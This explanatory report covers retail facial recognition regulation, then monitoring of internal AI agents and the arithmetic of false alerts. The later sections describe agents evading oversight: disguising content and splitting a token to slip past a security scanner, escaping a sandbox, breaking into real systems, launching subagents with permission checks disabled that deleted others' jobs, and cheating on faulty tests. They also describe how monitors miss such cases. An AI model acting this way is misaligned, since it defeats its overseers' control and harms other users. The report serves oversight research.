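Foodstuffs says its shops had already tried more security, staff training, better store layouts and, in smaller shops, fog cannons, which fill a room with thick fog during a robbery. It also considered weapon detectors and cameras that look for suspicious behaviour. It rejected all of these as substitutes because none identifies previous offenders before they do more harm.

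This is true, but it makes the comparison too favourable to face recognition. Hardly anything else can compete at recognising returning offenders, but if the aim is fewer assaults, a second guard at the door might do as well, and he can also deal with someone who has never offended before. Foodstuffs could have put extra guards in another 25 shops during the trial and compared the results. In *Privacy Commissioner comment on FRT trial*, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner had said that it needed to know whether face recognition made a significant difference "compared with other less privacy intrusive options". The trial tested none of those options, so it could not give a good answer.

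Guards are expensive, and a retailer may reasonably prefer a cheaper measure that works nearly as well. If it chose face recognition partly to save money, it should say so, because customers who accept being scanned for safety may feel differently about being scanned to save on wages.

Survey results on face recognition in shops depend on the question asked. Barker cited a survey of over 1,000 adults in which 79% accepted it even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. In the regulator's research, 49% had concerns about it. Dynon (2024), in *Foodstuffs' facial recognition survey results inconsistent with existing research*, doubted that the 79% figure fits with other studies. Both results could be right, since people can have concerns about face recognition and still accept it. Foodstuffs' own in-store survey may be more useful here. According to Sagen, the regulator reported that most people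 preferred more security staff to face recognition in principle.

### How five companies fared

| Company | Decision | Facts that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, US | Banned for five years in a settlement | The company did not measure errors or control the harm they caused |
| Bunnings, Australia | Ruled unlawful in 2024, but a tribunal allowed the use in February 2026 | Repeated violence and theft, and very fast deletion of unmatched faces |
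| Kmart, Australia | Ruled unlawful in 2025, with tribunal hearings due in early 2027 | The purpose was to catch refund fraud |
| Foodstuffs North Island, New Zealand | Trial found lawful in 2025 | Reduced harm, narrow watchlists and human checks |
| Facewatch, UK | Told of breaches in 2022, but the case closed in 2023 without action | A legitimate purpose, and changes the company had made or promised |

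Rite Aid's case is the least useful for judging whether face recognition is worth using. The FTC argued only that the company had used it carelessly, and didn't claim that no pharmacy could use it safely. A chain that tested its software, kept good records and warned its customers would have a much better defence.

### Bunnings and Kmart

Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, used face recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. In November 2024 the country's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. The Administrative Review Tribunal decided the company's appeal on 4 February 2026, according to *Facial recognition technology on trial*, by the law firm Gadens.

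Australian law normally requires consent before a company collects biometric data. A shop can't realistically get consent from everyone who walks in, so Bunnings relied on two exceptions, one for serious threats to health or safety and one for suspected unlawful activity. For both, the company had to show that it reasonably believed the collection was necessary.

The tribunal assessed this belief with a three-part test, according to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin:

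- suitability, meaning whether face recognition was an effective response to repeat offenders
- alternatives, meaning whether something less intrusive was available
- proportionality, meaning whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy

Kind had considered the same three things but asked whether the technology was actually necessary, while the tribunal asked whether Bunnings had reasonably believed it was. The tribunal's test is easier for a retailer to meet, because a company can have good reasons to believe in a system that later turns out to do little. Bunnings persuaded the tribunal with case studies and evidence of how it had weighed the privacy risks and other options. It did not need a trial of the technology like the one in New Zealand.

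The tribunal also relied on circumstances that few other retailers share. The *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says these included the size and layout of the stores and the stocking of items such as axes and drills that a violent customer could use as weapons.

Fast deletion also helped Bunnings. The system deleted unmatched faces after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, too soon for anybody to look at them. Bunnings conceded that even this counted as collecting personal data, and the tribunal agreed, so other shops can't argue that privacy law doesn't apply to a scan that lasts only an instant.

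Bunnings still lost part of the case. The tribunal agreed with Kind that the company had not properly told customers about the cameras, and that its privacy policy did not cover them adequately. The OAIC says the tribunal also found that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. Notice matters because a customer who doesn't know about the cameras cannot choose another shop or work out why a guard has stopped her. Some customers miss even good signs. Sagen reports that only 67% of customers surveyed in the New Zealand trial knew their supermarket was using face recognition.

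Kind did not appeal. She wrote that retailers should treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Some academics are less confident that retailers will do so. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* warns that the ruling raises worrying questions about consent and surveillance.

Bunnings now plans to use face recognition much more widely than it did in its trial. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the company will introduce it in South Australia in February 2027, in Victoria from the middle of that year and in other states later. Bunnings promises to delete unmatched faces within two seconds, which is far longer than 4.17 milliseconds but still too short for staff to browse the pictures.

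Kmart's challenge to a privacy ruling will test how far the Bunnings decision extends. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, ruled against Kmart in August 2025, and the OAIC says the tribunal is due to hear the challenge in early 2027. Kmart used face recognition to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. Refund fraud is a crime, so Kmart may be able to use the exception for unlawful activity, but refund fraud seldom puts anyone in danger. A shop can also check receipts at the returns desk without scanning everyone who comes in.

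According to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?*, the Australian government promised in 2023 to reform the Privacy Act, with new protections for face recognition, but has not yet put the reforms into effect. Until it does, the tribunal has to apply general rules to each case.

### New Zealand's approval and the rules that followed

New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, took a more active part. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, he had recommended the trial, and his office helped design its safeguards. Sagen questions whether the office could then judge the trial impartially. The concern is reasonable, but if the regulator had stayed out, Foodstuffs might have carried on using the system without measuring anything.

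Webster found in June 2025 that the intrusion was high, because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The most important safeguard for ordinary shoppers was that the system immediately deleted unmatched faces. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also credited the ban on sharing watchlists and the limits on who could be on them, which kept the system focused on people who had done something seriously harmful, particularly something violent.

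The finding applies only to the trial. The approval rested partly on the watchlist excluding petty thieves and not being shared between branches, so a shop that changes either condition loses some of the basis for it. Webster also wanted Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected the software's accuracy and how staff responded to matches. Warner reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the regulator did not consider the ruling "a green light" for other retailers.

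New Zealand has since introduced specific rules for biometric data. They applied to new systems from 3 November 2025 and to existing ones from 3 August 2026, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). A company must show that its system is necessary and proportionate and that it has considered less intrusive options.

Woolworths' trial of face recognition in two Auckland supermarkets will be an early test. In December 2026, the company said it was running the trial because incidents involving weapons had risen by 360% in four years. That percentage alone doesn't show how serious the problem is, since incidents could have risen from 5 to 23 or from 500 to 2,300. Woolworths did take some care before the trial, testing four suppliers' systems in a part of an office that customers don't use and checking their accuracy and how alerts reached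 staff.

### What the British regulator decided about Facewatch

In February 2022, the ICO wrote to Facewatch that the company had failed to balance its own interests, and those of its subscribers, against people's rights. The ICO's later summary (2023) said the breaches concerned fairness and transparency, the purposes for which Facewatch used data, how long it kept the data, and how it handled data about faces and alleged crimes. The regulator was also concerned about children's rights, but it accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose.

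Facewatch sent more information and promised changes, and in March 2023 the ICO closed the case without taking action. Most of the changes are blacked out in the published version of the ICO's letter, so a wrongly accused shopper cannot check whether Facewatch has kept its promises. The published text also gives no figure for how much crime the system prevents.

Facewatch then told the public that the ICO had found it "fully compliant with UK Data Protection law". On 16 May 2023 the ICO called such statements misleading and told the company to stop making them. Facewatch agreed within 15 minutes and apologised. The ICO explained that it had judged only certain aspects of Facewatch's service as it was at the time, and that it might take a different view if the service changed.

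Facewatch has changed its service a lot since then, and it now plans to send some alerts straight to the police. This is a good reason to repeat the balancing exercise, because someone wrongly added to the watchlist could face police officers as well as a shop manager.

Britain has no law specifically on face recognition in shops. The government has consulted on a face recognition law for the police, and Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) argues that it should cover private companies too. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), a response from academic researchers, proposes sorting uses into low, medium and high risk. High-risk uses would need certified technology and prior approval from an independent regulator. If a law like this had covered shops, Facewatch would have had to fix its breaches before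 switching on the cameras.

The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but that restriction doesn't apply to a shop acting for itself. European shops must comply with data protection law, which generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

### Portland's ban

Portland, Oregon, avoids these case-by-case judgements. Since January 2021 a city ordinance has barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. A shop there can't get permission by showing that it faces a lot of violence or has an excellent complaints procedure.

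The ban on face recognition is easy to follow and cheap to enforce, because nobody has to audit watchlists or work out whether a control group reported its thefts. But it applies equally to a shop whose staff regularly face threats with knives and one that occasionally loses a packet of cheese. It covers only face recognition, so cameras that look for unscanned goods at the till remain legal.

### The case for a ban and the case for regulated use

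Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told Information Age that there are "very few" responsible uses of face recognition and none in public places. He called the technology "privacy-invasive, unreliable, and fundamentally racist", and warned that employers could use it to time their workers' toilet breaks. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia objected that face recognition treats every customer as a suspect until the system proves otherwise. Big Brother Watch fears that cameras in every town could together track people wherever they go.

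These campaigners don't think safeguards can solve the problem. A shop that installs cameras to stop violence can later add shoplifters to its watchlist, then people who argue with staff, without changing the sign at the door. Customers also can't easily refuse if the only two supermarket chains in town both scan faces.

Retailers reply that they have a duty to protect their workers. Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26, and its managing director, Mike Schneider, says many involve repeat offenders. Denva Wren, head of safety at Woolworths New Zealand, says some staff have faced death threats and stalking. Carolyn Young of Retail NZ, a trade body, welcomed the Foodstuffs findings in a statement on Scoop and called face recognition "a powerful tool" for keeping staff safe. On this view, a ban would protect shoppers' privacy but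 leave staff less protected from known attackers who return.

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Pane also said that cameras help investigate crime but not prevent it, and that Bunnings' existing cameras do effectively the same thing as face recognition. The Foodstuffs trial is evidence against this, because those supermarkets already had ordinary CCTV and serious harm still seems to have fallen during the trial. Whether the technology is unreliable, as Sulston claims, depends on the software, the length of the watchlist and the staff.

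But people who think it is wrong to scan shoppers' faces on 100,000 innocent visits to prevent one incident will not change their minds if better software halves the false alerts. A more accurate estimate of the benefit wouldn't change their minds either, unless it showed that the benefit was enormous. They should support a ban like Portland's, even if they think face recognition works.

For everyone else, the answer should differ from shop to shop. If the system prevents 16% of serious incidents, a supermarket with 50 a year will avoid eight, while one with three a year will avoid about one every two years. The quieter shop may scan as many people and, with a watchlist of the same length, get as many false alerts. The average across a chain hides this difference, so a company that puts cameras in nearly all its stores will probably include some where they do more harm than good. A regulator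 could instead grant permission to one shop at a time, for a year, and renew it only if the shop publishes its incidents, alerts and wrongful approaches.

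## Monitoring AI agents: the monitors and their false alerts

AI companies increasingly use agents for their own work, including safety research and training new models. Some have a second AI model read what the agents did and report anything suspicious to staff, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The people who run these monitors face a more extreme version of the retailer's problem, because a large company may run millions of agent sessions a month, and perhaps only a handful include something seriously wrong.

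### What a monitor reads

OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the instructions the agent received, the agent's replies, its tool calls, such as commands to open a file or run a program, and the results of those calls. It also reads the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the agent writes down as it works.

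The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and gives each suspicious session a category and a severity. Staff see only the sessions it flags.

A monitor needs to see the whole session because each step can look innocent by itself. One OpenAI agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including disguising suspicious content and assembling it in small pieces. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later model that split an access token in two, then joined the halves when the program ran. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did this to keep a security scanner from recognising the token.

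Written reasoning made that case easy to judge, but it can also mislead a monitor. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic later ran its monitors on the logs of three of the incidents to see what share of each agent's actions they would have flagged.

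| Agent | Monitor that reads the reasoning | Same monitor without the reasoning | Classifier that checks each action before it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | About 50% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% | No figure | 55% |
| An internal research model | Enough to flag the incident | None | 7% |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The internal model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm, and without this admission the monitor flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and review any session that either run flags. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would cost about twice as much and produce the false alerts of both runs.

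Another kind of monitor, called a probe, is a small program that scores a session from numbers the language model calculates as it processes the text, rather than from the text itself. The model produces a long list of these numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, add up the results and average these sums over all the tokens. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already calculated the numbers.

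*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect users who ask its Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model reading the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The researchers got the fewest errors when they used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model, although the margins of error were wide.

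Probes work less well when real sessions differ from the ones they were trained on, particularly in length. Suppose 10 harmful tokens score 5 each and the rest score 0. The average is 0.5 in a request of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in a session of 10,000, which may be below the threshold. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by using the highest scores instead of the average, but they did not fully solve the problems caused by conversations with many turns or by users who disguise their requests.

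The labels can be wrong too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes trained on an AI judge's verdicts. If the judge mistakes legitimate security tests for attacks, the probes will learn to flag such tests. An evaluation that uses the same judge's labels will then count those false alerts as correct. Both sets of probes look for people misusing a model, so their results may not apply to an agent that misbehaves without being asked.

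### OpenAI's thousand alerts

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered an alert of the highest severity, which is for behaviour such as scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan.

Even if every moderate alert was false and there were only 20 million sessions, the false-alert rate for moderate alerts would be at most 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. There were about 46 of these alerts a week, few enough for people to investigate each one. The overall false-alert rate would be higher if the monitor also raised many minor alerts.

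The precision cannot be calculated from these figures, because OpenAI did not say how many alerts came from tests or how many of the others were correct. Suppose 600 alerts came from tests and 400 from ordinary work, and the agent had misbehaved in 100 of those 400 cases. Precision would be 70% if the test alerts count as correct, but 25% for ordinary work alone.

OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real use. It says the monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, and found others that might have gone unnoticed. That is a good sign, but as GovAI points out, it means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

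The absence of alerts at the highest severity is also hard to interpret. Assuming that misses are unrelated, a monitor that detects 90% of such cases would miss two in a row only 1% of the time, so there was probably at most one. If it detects only 10%, it would miss 28 in a row 5% of the time. Zero alerts are therefore much more reassuring when the monitor's detection rate is known.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups. But 0.1% of 20 million sessions is still 20,000, and agents may behave differently in unusual setups. The percentage also depends on what counts as traffic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that internal models had escaped a sealed test environment, in an incident that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chain-of-thought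 monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. A monitor that covered almost all ordinary coding could not have caught this incident.

### What Anthropic has published

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a similar system for Claude Code, its coding agent.

| | OpenAI, five months to March 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor read | Over 99.9% of traffic, on OpenAI's count | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees |
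| Alerts | About 1,000 in total, of moderate severity | About 10,000 a week, before filtering |
| What people checked | Flagged sessions | About 20 sessions a week, plus summaries of others |
| Most serious result in real use | None at the highest severity | None that would contribute significantly to the catastrophes Anthropic was looking for |

Anthropic's 10,000 alerts a week, compared with OpenAI's 46, don't show that its agents behave worse, because Anthropic counted everything its first monitor flagged, while OpenAI counted only alerts of a certain severity. At Anthropic, another Claude model then removed common kinds of false alert, and a third step summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full sessions, or about one for every 500 original alerts.

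Summaries let one person cover far more sessions than she could read. In a method that Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This works only if both rounds of summaries include the suspicious detail. If an agent worked normally for six hours and deleted one security check, its summary might mention only the normal work.

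By August, Anthropic's staff were reading about 50 sessions a week. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) shows that monitoring varied greatly by type of use. One monitor covered all output in which models had reasoned at length within the most common agent tools. Another covered 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which models used tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

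Sampling is more likely to catch long misbehaviour than short misbehaviour. If the monitor reads a random 0.2% of actions, it has a 2% chance of seeing any of an agent's 10 harmful actions. With 1,000 harmful actions, the chance is 86%. A monitor that also reads the earlier part of the session with each sample will do better, because one late sample can reveal an early mistake.

Sometimes there was no log to sample. Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents with the permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs that belonged to other people. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says METR,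 an organisation that evaluates AI models, had also found that Anthropic's monitoring missed all calls to such subagents.

Anthropic has published the outcome of one set of alerts about people misusing its models. For 11 months, contractors had used the models without the usual filters against biological weapons. Anthropic later had a model search the saved conversations, which came from about 133 million exchanges. Excluding deliberate tests, it flagged 62 conversations, none of which showed worrying misuse. Precision was therefore zero, but the search was still useful because the false-alert rate was low enough that somebody could check all 62 in a day or two.

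But reviewers' verdicts are sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff had sometimes dismissed alerts about flawed model-training tasks as false when the alerts were correct. A company that calculates its monitor's precision from such verdicts will underestimate it.

GovAI knew of no company other than OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about monitoring internal agents in this way. Google DeepMind's probe results concern requests from users rather than internal agents.

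### The arithmetic for rare misbehaviour

Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions and an agent does something seriously wrong in 10 of them. Its monitor detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 innocent sessions. It will raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 0.9% of its alerts will be correct, so reviewers will read more than 100 innocent sessions for each real case. At Anthropic's August rate of 50 sessions a week, reviewing all the alerts would take about 20 weeks.

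The company could add a second monitor that reads only the flagged sessions. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alerts. About 8 real cases and 10 false alerts would remain, a precision of 45%. The reviewers could check them all within a day or two.

This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but they may make the same ones, as two employees comparing the same faces might. For example, an agent doing an authorised security test runs the same commands as an attacker, so both monitors may wrongly flag it.

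If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 500 false alerts remain. In general, if F is the number of false alerts from the first monitor, c the share of them that the second always repeats, and k the share it keeps of the rest, then:

remaining false alerts = F × (c + (1 − c) × k)

| Share of mistakes the second monitor repeats | Real cases left | False alerts left | Precision |
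|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 10% | 8 | 109 | 7% |
| 50% | 8 | 505 | 2% |

Even a 10% overlap leaves 11 times as many false alerts as no overlap. With that overlap, improving k hardly helps, because 100 false alerts would remain even if the second monitor rejected all the others.

A company can easily measure how many false alerts two monitors share by taking 200 alerts from the first monitor that people have confirmed are false, running the second monitor on them and counting how many it flags again. Testing the second monitor on ordinary innocent sessions would produce far fewer false alerts, but it wouldn't measure this overlap. Monitors are likely to share more mistakes if they use the same model or similar instructions. In February Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as its monitor and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its filter, two models from the same developer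 and generation. It did not publish how many mistakes they shared.

A second stage can also discard real cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage in Anthropic's August tests cut false alerts by a factor of about 185 but discarded most of the real cases in two of the tests. In the example above, a filter like that would leave about 5 false alerts and at most 4 of the 10 real cases. Mowshowitz thinks the losses are probably fine if they are random, because repeated misbehaviour would still show up, but worrying if they follow a pattern.

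*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested AI filters on simulated attacks on computer networks and found that their performance depends on the evidence they receive. In several systems, the filter reduced false alerts only by throwing out real attacks, and the share of attacks detected fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In a better system, an earlier stage collected more of the evidence about each attack before passing it to the filter. Google's Gemini 4, used as the filter, then cut false alerts from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without losing any of the attacks that stage had found. A smaller, cheaper model halved the false alerts and lost one attack.

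The better system had a precision of 97%, but only because the test contained many attacks. On a network with one attack a day and one alert per detected attack, the same system, still detecting 67% of attacks and raising 3.3 false alerts a day, would have a precision of 17%.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

These calculations all depend on the number of real cases, which a company can only estimate. Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much the estimate depends on where the company looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six agent runs, or about 1 run in 23,500.

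That search had left out some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one for every 69 million transcripts searched.

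Both rates are correct, but the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on which one applies. If a monitor had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 0.01%, 28% of its alerts would be correct at the higher base rate, but only about 1 in 7,600 at the lower one. A company that monitors cybersecurity tests should use a rate from cybersecurity tests. Neither rate is a good guide to ordinary office work, where agents have less reason to break into anything.

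The count of four may also be too low, because AI models did much of the reading in both searches and could have misjudged the same session twice. When two searches find exactly the same cases, the method for estimating missed complaints in shops would put the number of missed cases at zero, but it assumes that the searches are independent.

Companies can learn about a case long after it happened. In a letter to Anthropic published by his office, US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident then known, from April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth incident, which dated from January. In April it had found none of these incidents, so an honest estimate of the base rate would have been zero.

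The base rate also differs between models and settings, and it can rise suddenly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Most of these agents used a single OpenAI model, and other models reacted less strongly. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated,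 and after seeing an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Small changes in the setting also affected how often agents cheated. Agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams, also with an empty record but without that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

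Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the results do not show how often this would happen at a company. But they show that a base rate measured on single agents can be badly wrong for teams. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of cheats and has a false-alert rate of 1%. Among 1,000 agents, it will raise about 72 alerts if 7% cheat and about 850 if 94% do. Nearly all of the 850 will be correct, but reviewers who planned for 72 won't be able to read them all.

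The base rate can also fall. After the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour, and changing them made similar incidents less common. A fix like this lowers the monitor's precision. If 100 correct alerts and 100 false ones become 10 correct and 100 false, precision drops from 50% to 9%, even though the monitor works as well as before and the agents are behaving better. A manager who judges the monitor only by its precision might switch it off.

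### Measuring missed cases with planted tests

A company is unlikely to find missed cases by reading random sessions that raised no alert. In the example of 10 million sessions, the monitor missed one real case, so reading 10,000 unflagged sessions would give about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The company can instead create sessions in which an agent does something seriously wrong and count how many the monitor flags, as police do with a test watchlist.

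Anthropic tested its February monitor on four sets of planted sessions.

| Planted sessions | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in which an AI model invented the results of the agent's tool calls | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

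The edited real sessions are probably the most realistic, but there were only five. A monitor that detects just 55% of such cases would catch all five about 5% of the time. A monitor would have to detect 92% of cases to have the same chance of catching everything in the set of 37.

These tests covered only the first monitor and not the filter behind it. GovAI wants companies to report how many planted cases reach a person and how many of those the reviewers take seriously, because the losses at each stage compound. Suppose the monitor covers 80% of sessions and detects 91% of the attacks in them, the filter keeps half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see. Staff would then catch only 29% of all attacks, although the company could truthfully report a detection rate of 91%.

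Planted tests are useful only if they resemble real cases, and they might not. People who write attacks for tests tend to make them obvious, while real misbehaviour can look more like a mistake, such as an agent deleting jobs it thought were its own. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company says the test is easier than real use in several ways. Agents, unlike most shoppers, may also adapt to the monitor.

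OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by using real incidents. An internal model that could work alone for very long periods had misbehaved in ways that the tests before its release had not revealed. It once spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in order to post its results on a public website. OpenAI recreated a few of these situations and ran the model again with a new monitor. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

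Testing the safeguards on these incidents gives better evidence than testing them on invented attacks, but OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing the incidents, so they should do well. OpenAI would learn more if it kept some incidents from the people who build the monitor and saved those for the final test. The model also might not misbehave again when somebody recreates the situation, so a replay without misbehavior may not show that the safeguards worked.

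Tests of the agents themselves, which a company might use to estimate the base rate, have a similar problem. Anthropic simulated a cybersecurity exercise like the one in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably much higher than those in normal use, because an AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

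The newer models caused severe harm only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true. They might behave better in a real situation, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, but it expects that its tests still have other gaps.

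## Responding when an AI agent is flagged

A shop manager who gets an alert can watch the customer, talk to them or throw them out. A company whose monitor flags an AI agent has more choices, and the harm from a false alert depends on which one it picks.

| Response | What a false alert costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | A few minutes of reading | The reviewer |
| Ask a person to approve the action | An interruption | The agent's user |
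| Block the action | A retry, or sometimes an unfinished task | The agent's user |
| Pause the session | All the work that would have happened before somebody looks | The user and anyone waiting for the result |
| Suspend the account | The use of the product, perhaps for good | The customer |
| Withdraw or retrain the model | Weeks of use or training | Every user, and the developer |

### Asking a person

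Coding agents have usually asked their users for permission before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people respond to these requests. An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

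Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of the drop may be because testers who clicked through everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, but it looks a lot like fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier it compared them with. Even so, 13.6% is a very poor result for a check that many developers rely on.

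The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This may be because plans need more correction, but a person is also more likely to read one substantial question than each of fifty small ones.

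### Blocking the action

Anthropic's classifier, called auto mode, checks risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true share of such actions it lets through could be about 8% to 30%.

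In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

An agent normally needs only one retry after a false block, so a developer can tolerate quite a lot of them. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 1,000 harmless actions would have about four. But the system stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and if no user is there to ask, it ends the session. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. If it was running overnight, it might stop at 2 a.m. and the developer might not find out until morning.

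OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where they needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

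These low rates come from ordinary work at the companies that built the reviewers. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of a project or cancelling a job. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 unacceptable actions and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. That is a false-alert rate of 19.8%, about 50 times Anthropic's 0.4%. The test was meant to be hard, and an AI judge did much of the labelling, but a company whose staff give vague instructions should expect a higher rate than Anthropic's.

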